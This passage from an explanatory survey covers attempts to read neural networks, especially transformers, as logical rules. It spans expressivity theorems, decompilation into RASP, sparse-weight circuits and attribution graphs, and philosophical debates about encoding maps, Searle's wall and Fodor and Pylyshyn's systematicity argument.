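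The fourth result comes from *Knee-Deep in C-RASP* (2025), which also shows that a formula of depth k corresponds to a transformer with k layers. The last comes from *Characterizing the Expressivity of Fixed-Precision Transformer Language Models* (Li and Cotterell, 2025). *Characterizing the Expressivity of Local Attention in Transformers* (2026) adds a matching equivalence for transformers whose attention reaches back only a fixed number of positions.

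The two fixed-precision results lead to different logics because they rest on different assumptions about rounding. If every intermediate value must come from a finite set of numbers, a running total eventually stops growing, so the network can't determine whether a long text contains more a's than b's. The counting logic can express this condition, but the logic whose only temporal operator is "at some earlier position" can't. The formula one can hope to find therefore depends on how the network's arithmetic is assumed to work. *The Role of Logic and Automata in Understanding Transformers* (2025) distinguishes four such assumptions, from a fixed number of bits to unlimited precision.

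### Fibring

*From Neural Networks to Logical Theories* (El Harzli, Cuenca Grau and colleagues, 2025; presented at a machine-learning conference in 2026) matches graph networks and transformers with modal logics combined by a method called fibring. A modal logic evaluates formulas at "worlds", and the formula □P is true at a world if P is true at every world accessible from it. Fibring adds functions that map a world of one logic to a world of another.

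Neural networks can be fibred in a similar way. The values in one network determine the weights and inputs of a second, whose result goes back into the first. El Harzli and colleagues construct a modal formula that is true at the world representing an input exactly when the fibred network outputs yes. They also show how to rewrite graph networks and transformers as fibred networks.

This correspondence is exact but narrower than the equivalences above. Each graph, and each vertex in it, needs its own formula, and a transformer needs a new formula when the text length changes. The proof also assumes hard attention, in which a head attends only to the tokens with the highest score, whereas current language models spread their attention over many tokens. El Harzli and colleagues leave to future work the search for a single formula that covers all inputs.

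### Why a formula can exist and still be unreadable

The core of the fibring formula is a truth-table DNF, with one conjunction for every yes-or-no input that the first network accepts. The □ symbols represent the rest of the computation without spelling it out. Two worlds are accessible from each other if the network gives the same output for both, so a reader has to run the network to find out what □ means.

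Other translations are unreadable because a single number in the list that represents a token rarely has a meaning of its own, partly because of superposition. Yet these translations usually produce a formula for each number, as Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) point out in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*. Fixed precision keeps the formulas finite, but they can still be very large, since two 16-bit numbers have about 4.3 billion combinations.

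The theorems also compare classes of networks. An equivalence determines which properties some transformer could compute, but it doesn't identify the one a particular transformer computes, which is usually what a reader wants to know.

### Decompiling transformers into short programs

In 2021, Weiss and colleagues designed RASP, a programming language whose basic operations mirror those of a transformer. *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024) describes two later steps. In 2023, Lindner and colleagues built Tracr, a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformer weights, and Friedman and colleagues trained restricted transformers that can be converted into programs. Huang and colleagues wanted to recover programs from transformers trained in the ordinary way.

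Their method first rewrites the whole transformer as a program without changing what it computes. This requires replacing one component, layer normalisation, with a simpler linear version. Each route that information can take through the layers gets its own variable, so the program grows exponentially with depth. The method then deletes every part whose removal hardly affects the output and, where possible, replaces the remaining tables of numbers with simple operations such as "select the same token".

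One transformer with four layers and four attention heads per layer learned to find the most frequent letter in a string. Its exact program had 16,201,616 lines, and the pruned one had three. The pruned program calculates each letter's share of the string, uses these shares as scores, and outputs the letter with the highest score.

Another program checks brackets that may be nested up to four deep. It lists which symbols may come next:

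- an opening bracket, if fewer than four brackets are open
- a closing bracket, if at least one is open
- the end of the string, if none is open

Attention computes averages, so the transformer has no direct count of the open brackets. It compares the difference between the shares of opening and closing brackets with the share of the start marker, which occurs once. After two opening brackets, the difference is 2/3, twice the start marker's share of 1/3, so two brackets are open.

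Huang and colleagues trained transformers with up to four layers on strings of fewer than 50 symbols, then tested them on strings of up to 150. They counted a decompilation as successful if, on at least 90 per cent of strings, the program gave the same answers as the transformer at every position that mattered.

| Tasks | Worked on longer strings | Of these, decompiled | Failed on longer strings | Of these, decompiled |
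|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms, such as sorting and copying | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages, such as nested brackets | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

Huang and colleagues think the failures on the right occurred because the transformers probably never learned a short program. This is plausible, but the method also failed on the five languages in the middle, where the transformers had learned a general solution. Huang and colleagues doubt that a whole language model could be written as a simple RASP program, though parts of one might be.

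### A transformer that tries every truth assignment

Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistically Interpreting a Transformer-based 2-SAT Solver*, interpreted a two-layer transformer that decided whether logical formulas were satisfiable. Each formula had ten clauses of two literals each and at most five different variables. The transformer was right on 99.76 per cent of new formulas.

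The first layer splits the formula into clauses. At the second literal of each clause, attention collects information about both literals. Palumbo and colleagues' encoding map compares the resulting list of numbers with a typical list for each possible clause. It identified every clause in the test set correctly, apart from the order of its literals, which makes no logical difference.

The second layer tests truth assignments. Only 34 of its 512 hidden neurons matter for the answer, and all of them push the output towards "satisfiable". Each activates on formulas that are true under particular assignments. Together, they cover all 32 possible assignments to five variables, and the output is roughly an OR of the 34 neurons. This method is easy to carry out with five variables but would be impractical with 50.

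Palumbo and colleagues compared two kinds of rule for each neuron. The simpler kind is an OR, such as "the formula is true under assignment 3 or assignment 17". The other is a decision tree, which can also express that an assignment makes the neuron less active.

| Test | Error with ORs | Error with decision trees |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting which of the 34 neurons are active | 30.9% | 18.2% |
| Predicting the transformer's answer | 0.29% | 1.28% |

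(The figures are upper ends of confidence intervals.)

An error in the first row means that at least one of the 34 predictions was wrong. If the errors were independent, the 18.2 per cent error rate would correspond to only about 0.6 per cent per neuron. The simpler rules describe the neurons less accurately but predict the final answer better, so a test of the answer alone would have favoured them. They probably predict it better because a single active neuron is enough for "satisfiable", and it hardly matters which one.

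The rules also leave out how active a neuron is. To put the rules' yes-or-no values back into the transformer, the researchers had to set each active neuron to 2, although anything above 0.5 counted as active. Without this amplification, the transformer's answer changed for 13.5 per cent of formulas when the rules were ORs and 24.9 per cent when they were decision trees.

### Transformers with most weights set to zero

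Another approach is to train transformers to be easier to read. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, a study from OpenAI, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. A neuron with so few connections can't easily take part in many rules at once.

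The researchers then chose 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that still performed well when they froze everything outside it at its average value. Circuits in the sparse transformers had about one sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary transformers that predicted code equally well.

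The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections, and one can read it as follows:

1. One neuron is positive for any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second.
3. If the copied value is positive, the output is a double mark, and otherwise a single one.

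A second circuit determines whether a list of numbers needs one closing bracket or two. It averages an "opening bracket" signal over all tokens so far and outputs two brackets if the average exceeds a threshold. Two opening brackets give an average of 0.2 among ten tokens but only 0.05 among 40, so reading the circuit as "count the open brackets" would be wrong for long lists. Gao and colleagues predicted from the circuit that a long nested list would make the transformer answer incorrectly, and it did. Ordinary transformers of similar ability made the same mistake.

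Each circuit accounts only for its own task. The components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections, 32 of which serve other purposes. The main components of the bracket circuit have 283 connections. Gao and colleagues spent about a day of work on each circuit they interpreted by hand.

Setting more of a transformer's weights to zero, with the total number of weights fixed, makes its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. Making the transformer larger while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improves both, but Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Sparse transformers also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones of the same ability, so the researchers don't expect them to reach the level of the best language models. They have begun to train sparse transformers alongside ordinary ones,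 with a translation between the two at each layer, so that changing a feature in the sparse one has a similar effect on the ordinary one.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, asked whether single weights have a readable purpose across all kinds of text, not just in one task. They set a weight to zero and recorded where the predictions changed. A language model then wrote short Python conditions to describe these places, such as "the token is 'import' or 'from'".

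A condition passed if it held at no more than half of all positions, if restoring the weight only where it held undid at least 75 per cent of the damage, and if restoring the weight only where it did not hold undid at most 25 per cent. The last column below shows the number of weights that passed reliably on ten further samples of text.

| Transformer | Nonzero weights that passed on one new sample | Passed reliably |
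|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, simple stories | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Ordinary, simple stories | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Ordinary, varied text (Pythia-70m) | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The four transformers ranked in the same order whichever language model wrote the conditions, but the percentages differed by up to about 30 points, so they depend on the language model's skill as well as on how readable the weights are. The conditions also use only nearby tokens, so they can't express a context such as "inside an open string". Even a perfect condition would describe only when a weight matters, not what it contributes to the calculation.

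### Features and attribution graphs

Researchers usually interpret existing language models using features, which they find with sparse autoencoders or transcoders. A transcoder uses features to predict a layer's output from its input. Researchers can replace the original layers with transcoders and calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the next word. An attribution graph shows these contributions for one text.

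Part of such a graph can resemble a rule. Suppose features P and Q contribute 3 and 2 to feature R, which has a threshold of 4. Together they activate R, but neither is enough alone, so the rule is "if P and Q, then R". In another text, attention might give P more weight and raise its contribution to 5, which would activate R without Q. A rule that is correct for one text can therefore be incomplete for others.

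Gao and colleagues review how much these methods leave unexplained. Marks and colleagues built circuits from autoencoder features, but needed thousands of features and hundreds of thousands of connections to explain a behaviour. Ameisen and colleagues produced attribution graphs for commercial language models. These graphs don't fully explain why attention heads attend to particular tokens, though later work has made some progress on this. The connections between features that hold across texts are also so noisy that each text needs its own graph. Researchers generally understand only partly the calculations underlying the readable part of these circuits, so a clear graph may reflect the choice of features as well as the model.

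### NEUROLOGIC on a language model

*NEUROLOGIC* uses a method that avoids tracing connections. It applies the method to a version of DistilBERT that sorts tweets into anger, joy, optimism and sadness. DistilBERT is a language model with six layers and about 66 million weights and thresholds.

For each neuron and emotion, the method tries different activation cut-offs. At each cut-off, it adds the share of tweets with that emotion that score above it to the share of other tweets that score below it. A total of 2 means perfect separation. The method keeps the 15 best neurons for each emotion and turns every pattern of active and inactive neurons that occurs in the examples into a conjunction. A decision tree then shortens the list of conjunctions.

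| Layer the rules use | Conjunctions for all four emotions | Accuracy of the rules |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 240 | 38.9% |
| 3 | 280 | 62.8% |
| 5 | 149 | 78.9% |
| 6 | 114 | 80.58% |

The language model was right on 80.59 per cent of the tweets. Although the rules were similarly accurate, their fidelity to the model could be as low as 61 per cent. The best rules also start from the last layer, after most of the model's processing. They show how 15 neurons per emotion separate the answers, but not how five earlier layers made those neurons so informative.

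Translating the neurons into words loses more. The researchers masked keywords to link the main sadness rule in the last layer to conditions such as "'sad' at the end" and "'lost' after the subject". The resulting keywords reached an F1 score of 0.499 for detecting sad tweets, which is better than the 0.297 of a published emotion dictionary but still weak. The neurons probably respond to much that a list of keywords can't capture.

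### Outputs as sums of ANDs and ORs

*Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns* (Zhang, Ren and Lou, 2026) studies the largest models covered here, with up to 14 billion parameters, without looking at any neurons. Its method divides one input into parts, such as phrases, and masks every possible combination of them. It then explains the resulting outputs as a sum of AND effects, which apply when all the parts in a group are present, and OR effects, which apply when at least one is.

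Suppose a model scores how positive a review is, and we mask the words "not" and "good" in turn.

| Words present | Output | Effects that apply |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | none |
| "not" | −1 | −1 for "not" |
| "good" | 3 | 3 for "good" |
| Both | −2 | −1, 3, and −4 for "not AND good" |

The last effect captures how "not" reverses the meaning of "good". The result is a weighted list of formulas, much like one in penalty logic, but its weights add up to an output instead of ranking truth assignments.

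Zhang and colleagues prove that such effects can match the model's output for all masked versions of the input, which they call universal matching. This is less informative than it sounds, because the same would work for any outputs, even random numbers. Ten phrases have 1,024 masked versions, and a starting value plus one AND effect for each of the 1,023 possible groups of phrases is always enough to reproduce 1,024 outputs.

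Ten phrases or image patches can produce about 2,000 possible AND and OR effects, but the 100 strongest accounted for 99.7 per cent of the variation in the outputs. On average, between 10 and 79 effects were large enough to matter, depending on the model. Larger language models did not need noticeably more effects than smaller ones.

To explain this, Zhang and colleagues derive a limit on the number of important effects from two conditions. The average output must rise steadily as more phrases become visible, and it must not change abruptly. These conditions exclude parity, whose output switches between 0 and 1 with every additional true input and which needs all 1,023 effects when only ANDs are used. Most of the inputs they tested met both conditions. However, the limit also depends on how much positive and negative effects cancel, which they measured in real models but did not derive.

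There are several reasons for caution about calling these effects the model's rules:

- They describe one input and its masked versions. If someone adds a new word, the calculation has to start again.
- The researchers chose the ten phrases by hand. A text with 100 separate words has about 10³⁰ masked versions, too many to test.
- Texts with half their phrases masked are unlike ordinary text, so the model's outputs for them may not reflect how it normally works.
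- The same outputs have many exact descriptions, because "A OR B" equals A + B − (A AND B). The method chooses the one with the smallest total effect, which need not resemble the calculation inside the model.

Zhang and colleagues accept part of the last objection, writing that AND-OR effects are neither the only possible representation nor fully equivalent to the function the model computes. They also found that effects often recur, which supports their account. For photographs of people with glasses, each divided into nine parts of the face, the 100 most common effects covered 83 per cent of the important ones in an average photograph. For three-dimensional models of motorbikes, the figure was 68.7 per cent.

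Simple effects also carried over better between models. The researchers trained two image networks on different halves of a data set and compared their effects on the same pictures. Effects that the other network shared made up more than 70 per cent of one network's total effect for single image patches, but only about a third for groups of six patches. A short AND is therefore more likely than a long one to reflect something general about the images rather than an accident of one network's training.

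## Whether a rule is in the network or only in the reading

Reading a network as logic requires an encoding map, a choice of which network states represent which truth assignments. The obvious map treats active neurons as true conditions and inactive ones as false. But the weights don't determine this choice, and someone free to choose any map can read any consistent set of rules into any network.

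Odense and d'Avila Garcez (2025), in *A semantic framework for neurosymbolic computation*, show how easily a network can be said to encode rules. Suppose a network always settles into the same state. If we map that state to all the truth assignments that satisfy a set of rules, and map every other state to anything at all, the network "encodes" those rules, whatever their subject. We can make the same network encode different rules by changing only the map.

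The problem also occurs in milder forms in ordinary practice, because a cut-off that turns a graded output into a yes or a no is part of the map too. D'Avila Garcez and Odense consider a network with outputs of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.2 and the rule "Y₁ and Y₂ and not Y₃". If the outputs are independent probabilities, the rule holds with probability 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.192, which can serve as a measure of fidelity. With a cut-off of 0.5, Y₁ is false, so the rule fails and the fidelity is 0. If the cut-off is lowered to 0.3, the rule holds and the fidelity is 1.

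### One gate, several logical functions

A neuron with two weights of 1 and a threshold of 1.5 computes AND if 1 stands for true. If 0 stands for true in both the inputs and the output, the same neuron computes OR, because its output is true unless both inputs are false. In general, swapping true and false turns "at least M of N" into "at least N − M + 1 of N", so a majority vote such as "at least 2 of 3" stays the same.

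In *On Two Different Kinds of Computational Indeterminacy*, Papayannopoulos, Fresco and Shagrir discuss an electronic gate with three voltage ranges. Its output is high (7–10 volts) if exactly one input is high, low (0–3 volts) if both inputs are low, and medium (4–6 volts) otherwise. The last three columns show what the gate computes under three encoding maps, where 1 means true.

| Inputs | Output | Only high is true | Medium and high are true | Only low is true |
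|---|---|---|---|---|
| low, low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| low, medium | medium | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 | 1, 0 → 0 |
| medium, medium | medium | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| low, high | high | 0, 1 → 1 | 0, 1 → 1 | 1, 0 → 0 |
| medium, high | high | 0, 1 → 1 | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| high, high | medium | 1, 1 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| **Function** | | **XOR** | **OR** | **AND** |

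The maps for OR and AND group the voltages the same way and differ only in which group counts as true. The map for XOR puts the medium voltages in the other group, and renaming the groups can't turn XOR into OR. All three readings are correct for every input, so a fidelity test can't distinguish them.

The ambiguity also arises in arithmetic. A device that adds also multiplies if each number x in it stands for 2ˣ, since 1 + 2 = 3 then means 2 × 4 = 8. Slide rules multiply this way, by adding lengths.

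### Searle's wall

The general problem became known through *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (Searle, 1990), which argues against viewing the brain as a digital computer. The paper starts from the standard definition, on which an object runs a program if we can assign 0s and 1s to its states so that they follow the program's steps. A wall contains so many moving molecules that some pattern in their movements matches the structure of WordStar, a word processor of the time. On this definition, a large enough wall runs every program, including the brain's. Calling the brain a computer would then explain nothing, because the wall would be one too.

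The philosopher Hilary Putnam had argued similarly that one can match the states of any physical system with those of any abstract machine. For example, one can match a clock with the CILP network for the logic program "C if A; C if B; A". Starting with everything false, the network first makes A true, then A and C. If 12:00 stands for "everything false", 12:01 for "only A true", and every later minute for "A and C true", the clock "runs" the program, but whoever drew up this map had to work out the answers first. The map also covers only one run. The network can also start with only B true, and to match that run, someone would have to work out another answer and add another entry to the map.

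Papayannopoulos and colleagues describe how the philosopher David Chalmers ruled out such cases by adding two requirements to a match with one sequence of events. The system's states must cause one another in the right way, and the match must also hold for what the system would have done in other circumstances. However, all the readings of the three-voltage gate meet both requirements, so the requirements rule out some maps but don't always leave only one.

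Searle accepted that a stricter definition would probably exclude the wall. His deeper objection was that a voltage is a 1 only if someone treats it as one, so 0s and 1s are not physical properties like mass.

### A definition of encoding

Odense and d'Avila Garcez define what it means for a network to encode a set of rules, given three components:

1. The encoding map assigns a set of truth assignments to each state of the network. It needs a set because a state may leave some conditions open. For example, a network with neurons only for A and B leaves C open.
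2. The stable states are those in which the network ends up, including any that it keeps revisiting in an endless cycle.
3. The aggregation function combines the sets for all the stable states into one, usually by taking their union or their intersection.

If the final set isn't empty and all its truth assignments satisfy the rules, the network is a "neural model" of the rules. It is also a "semantic encoding" if everything true in all those assignments follows from the rules. Usually this means that the final set contains exactly the assignments that satisfy the rules.

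Their example has two neurons, A and B. Each has a weight of −1 from itself, a weight of −1.5 from the other, and a threshold of −2. Both update at the same time.

| Current A, B | Sum at A | Sum at B | Next A, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 1, 1 |
| 0, 1 | −1.5 | −1 | 1, 1 |
| 1, 0 | −1 | −1.5 | 1, 1 |
| 1, 1 | −2.5 | −2.5 | 0, 0 |

From any starting point, the network soon alternates between "both active" and "both inactive", so its "stable" states are the two states in this cycle. Odense and d'Avila Garcez compare this to the Necker cube, a line drawing that people see alternately as two different cubes. With the obvious map, the union of the two sets contains the assignments in which A and B are both true or both false. These are exactly the assignments that satisfy "A if and only if B", so the network is a semantic encoding of that formula.

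The network is also a neural model of "A implies B", which is true in both cases. But it doesn't semantically encode that formula, because "B implies A" is true in both cases too and doesn't follow from "A implies B".

The other two components matter as much as the map. No assignment makes A and B both true and both false, so the intersection would be empty and the network would encode nothing. Intersection is right when each state describes only part of the situation. In another example, the network processes one of four objects at a time and indicates whether it has each of two properties. Each stable state therefore describes one object, and only the intersection describes all four.

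Counting the cycle as stable is also a choice. In the two-neuron network, each neuron's next value is "not both A and B". Interpreted as a CILP network, this is the program "A if not A; A if not B; B if not A; B if not B". A model of a logic program is an assignment that the program leaves unchanged, and this program has none. The same weights and map can therefore be read as either "A if and only if B" or a program without a model.

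### Which maps to allow

The definition leaves open which maps are acceptable, but Odense and d'Avila Garcez discuss several restrictions. The most common gives each condition its own neuron. This rules out the trick with the single stable state, because that state now has to stand for particular truth values. But the network then needs at least as many neurons as there are conditions, so it can't represent rules about infinitely many objects. A more general map avoids this limit by using some neurons to indicate which object a condition is about and others to give the condition's truth value.

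In the version with one neuron per condition, all neurons must use the same translation from activity to truth. This rules out counting A as true when active and B as true when inactive, which would turn "A if and only if B" into XOR. But it still allows swapping true and false for every neuron, so the same network can be read as computing either AND or OR.

One could also require that small changes in a state produce only small changes in its meaning, or that an update never make a true condition false. The two-neuron network violates the second requirement whenever it switches from both neurons active to both inactive.

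The framework also requires the map to ignore hidden neurons, which removes much of the freedom to invent meanings. But this also means that two XOR networks with different hidden neurons encode the same formula, and the definition doesn't determine whether a particular hidden neuron stands for "A and not B".

Philosophers have looked for something outside the map that makes one reading correct. *Miscomputing Individualistically* describes the mechanistic answer, which is that the system's components and their organisation determine how to group its states. *Teleofunction in the service of computational individuation* develops a version of this answer that appeals to the system's purpose. Shagrir argues in *On Egan's Conception of Computation* that what the states represent determines which function the system computes.

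Shagrir illustrates this with a system that connects two sensors to an arm. A similar arrangement for the three-voltage gate shows how the surroundings can determine which rule best describes the same gate. Suppose each sensor sends the gate a high voltage when something touches it and a low one otherwise. If the arm's motor needs at least 4 volts, the arm moves when something touches either sensor or both, so OR is the natural description. If the motor needs 7 volts, the arm moves only when something touches exactly one sensor, so XOR is the better description. The philosopher Frances Egan, who discusses Shagrir's example in *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir*, regards what a system's states represent as a gloss on the computation. Shagrir objects that if representation helps determine the computation, then the computation is partly a gloss too.

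The way an artificial network is used usually settles what its inputs and outputs mean. For example, whoever prepared the promoter data decided which input stands for "C at position −37" and which output means "promoter", but nobody decided what the hidden neurons stand for. D'Avila Garcez and Odense suggest judging an encoding by whether it bears on the network's ability to learn its data, much as some philosophers ask whether a computation benefits the organism. They add that nobody has yet stated general conditions for this. The existing restrictions are enough to reject the claim that a wall runs a program, but not to single out one reading of every network.

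### Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma

An older dispute starts from the human mind and asks whether neural networks offer an alternative to explaining thought by symbols and rules. Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988), in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, argued that they don't. One can set out their argument as follows:

1. Thought is systematic. For example, anyone who can think that Ann phoned Bob can also think that Bob phoned Ann.
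2. Explaining this requires symbols that combine into larger structures. The two thoughts then contain the same parts in a different arrangement, so a mind that can form one can form the other.
3. A network without such structures can't explain why thought is systematic, so it isn't an adequate theory of thought.
4. A network with such structures implements a symbolic system, so it isn't an alternative to one.

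McLaughlin's *Systematicity redux* presents the last two steps as a dilemma. Either way, networks can at most show how the brain carries out symbolic processing, as a circuit diagram shows how a computer runs a program.

Hinton's family-tree network illustrates the third step. It has one set of neurons for the person in the question and another for the person in the answer. It stores what it learns about Colin as the subject of a question in different weights from what it learns about Colin as an answer. The network may learn both, but its design doesn't guarantee that if it learns one, it will learn the other.

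Defenders of networks can reject the second step by explaining systematic thought without symbols. Several models from the following years were meant to do this, but *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) called it generally unclear whether they succeeded. The fourth step is easier to defend if "implements" means an exact match, since Fodor and Pylyshyn's opponents agreed that threshold neurons can form any computing machine. It is harder to defend if a network only approximates a symbolic system.

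### Smolensky's approximate rules

Such approximation is central to Smolensky's *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (1988). The paper offers a way out of Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma, though it isn't strictly a reply to them, since they already discuss it in their own paper.

Smolensky assumes that a single neuron usually stands for something finer than an everyday concept, so a concept corresponds to a pattern across many neurons. The network computes numerically, satisfying many "soft" constraints at once, each of which can be outweighed by others. At a higher level of description, the patterns can look like symbols and the changes between them like the application of rules. Hard rules may describe the network's competence, meaning what it can do under ideal conditions. Its actual behaviour will typically deviate from them, because it results from the soft constraints and the rules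 play no part in the computation.

If this is right, a network can resemble a symbolic system without exactly implementing one. Smolensky wrote that it was far from clear whether networks had enough computational power for high-level thought. In *Epistemological Challenges for Connectionism* (1987), John McCarthy, one of the founders of symbolic AI, thought the idea that the symbolic level isn't self-sufficient was well worth exploring, especially where intuition matters.

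Logic can express soft constraints. Pinkas's penalty logic describes a Hopfield network exactly, using formulas that can outweigh one another. But each formula has a numerical penalty, so this exact description is more than a plain list of rules.

### A rule with 99 per cent fidelity

Both papers have implications for results such as the 99 per cent fidelity of MofN's promoter rules, though neither is about rule extraction. These implications are easier to see in the earlier example of a single neuron, where MofN's averaging of the weights made the neuron's rule wrong for one of its 128 input combinations, a fidelity of 99.2 per cent.

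Smolensky would expect the exception, because the weighted sum is the exact law and the rule approximates it. The two disagree on a combination whose sum is 10.1, barely above the threshold of 10, while every other combination that activates the neuron exceeds the threshold by at least 2. The exception therefore occurs where the approximation has the least room for error, and the neuron will produce it whenever it receives that combination.

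Fodor and Pylyshyn could accept the exception and keep the rule, since someone who knows how to add can still make mistakes. But this defence is weak here, because the neuron's weights fully account for all 128 answers, so the exception isn't a failure to carry out a rule.

Even a fidelity of 100 per cent would not settle Fodor and Pylyshyn's question. In propositional logic, "Ann phoned Bob" and "Bob phoned Ann" are separate conditions, p and q, that share no parts. A perfect set of propositional rules could therefore describe a network that handles p but not q. Supporting their view would require finding internal states for "Ann", "Bob" and "phoned" that the network combines in different ways, and fidelity doesn't measure this.

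### Testing whether a network uses a rule

A rule fits a network if it gives the same answers. The network uses the rule if parts of the network also correspond to parts of the rule and produce the answer in the way the rule describes. High fidelity, meaning that the rule's answers closely match the network's, is evidence only of fit. For example, in the transformer that tests whether formulas are satisfiable, the rules that best predicted its answers were worse at predicting its neurons' activations.

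To test whether a network uses a rule, one can change a neuron or weight that the rule names, use the rule to predict the effect, and then run the network to check the prediction. The two XOR networks compared earlier are convenient for this test. The first joins "A and not B" and "B and not A" with OR, and the second is active when "A or B" holds but "A and B" doesn't.

| A | B | Both networks, unchanged | First network without "A and not B" | Second network without "A and B" |
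|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The formula "(A and not B) or (B and not A)" matches the output of both networks on every input. If a network uses this formula, there should be a neuron whose removal leaves only "B and not A". The first network has one. In the second, removing the "A and B" neuron leaves "A or B", and removing the "A or B" neuron makes the output always false, so the formula's two halves don't correspond to separate hidden neurons there.

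Changing a weight can test a single condition. In the first network, setting the weight from B to the "A and not B" neuron to zero should delete "not B" from the formula. This leaves "A or (B and not A)", which is equivalent to "A or B". Only the answer for both inputs true should change, and it does, from no to yes.

Tests that change part of a system can also show that an encoding map is arbitrary. In the CILP network, removing the hidden neuron for "C if B" removes that rule and leaves the others. The clock that supposedly runs the same program has no part whose removal would do this. The tests can't decide between the AND and OR readings of a neuron, because the readings differ only in swapping true and false everywhere, and both predict the same activity after every change. For the same reason, the choice between them hardly matters in practice. In *Computational indeterminacy and explanations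 in cognitive science*, Papayannopoulos, Fresco and Shagrir take a similar view of brains, arguing that the methods scientists use to confirm physical hypotheses can also give good reasons for choosing one computational description.

A rule can also hold whatever the weights are. D'Avila Garcez and Odense point out that a network whose last step selects the class with the highest output always satisfies the rule "exactly one class is true". This rule has perfect fidelity even before training, because it comes from the selection step and not from anything the network has learned.

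A failed prediction is harder to interpret than a successful one. If several neurons do the same job, switching one off may change nothing even though the network uses the rule. Setting a neuron to a value it never normally takes may disrupt the network for reasons unrelated to the rule. It is therefore better to copy in the neuron's value from another input, as Huang, Geiger and colleagues did when they tested GPT-4's explanations of neurons.

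The same technique could test Fodor and Pylyshyn's view. If a network has a reusable state for "Ann", copying that state from the caller's place to the recipient's should make the network answer as if someone had phoned Ann. Changing an activation gradually could test Smolensky's view. In the earlier example of a graded output, lowering A from 0.89 to 0.55 switches off the later neuron. A still counts as true at 0.55, so under the hard rule "if A, then yes" the output should not change.
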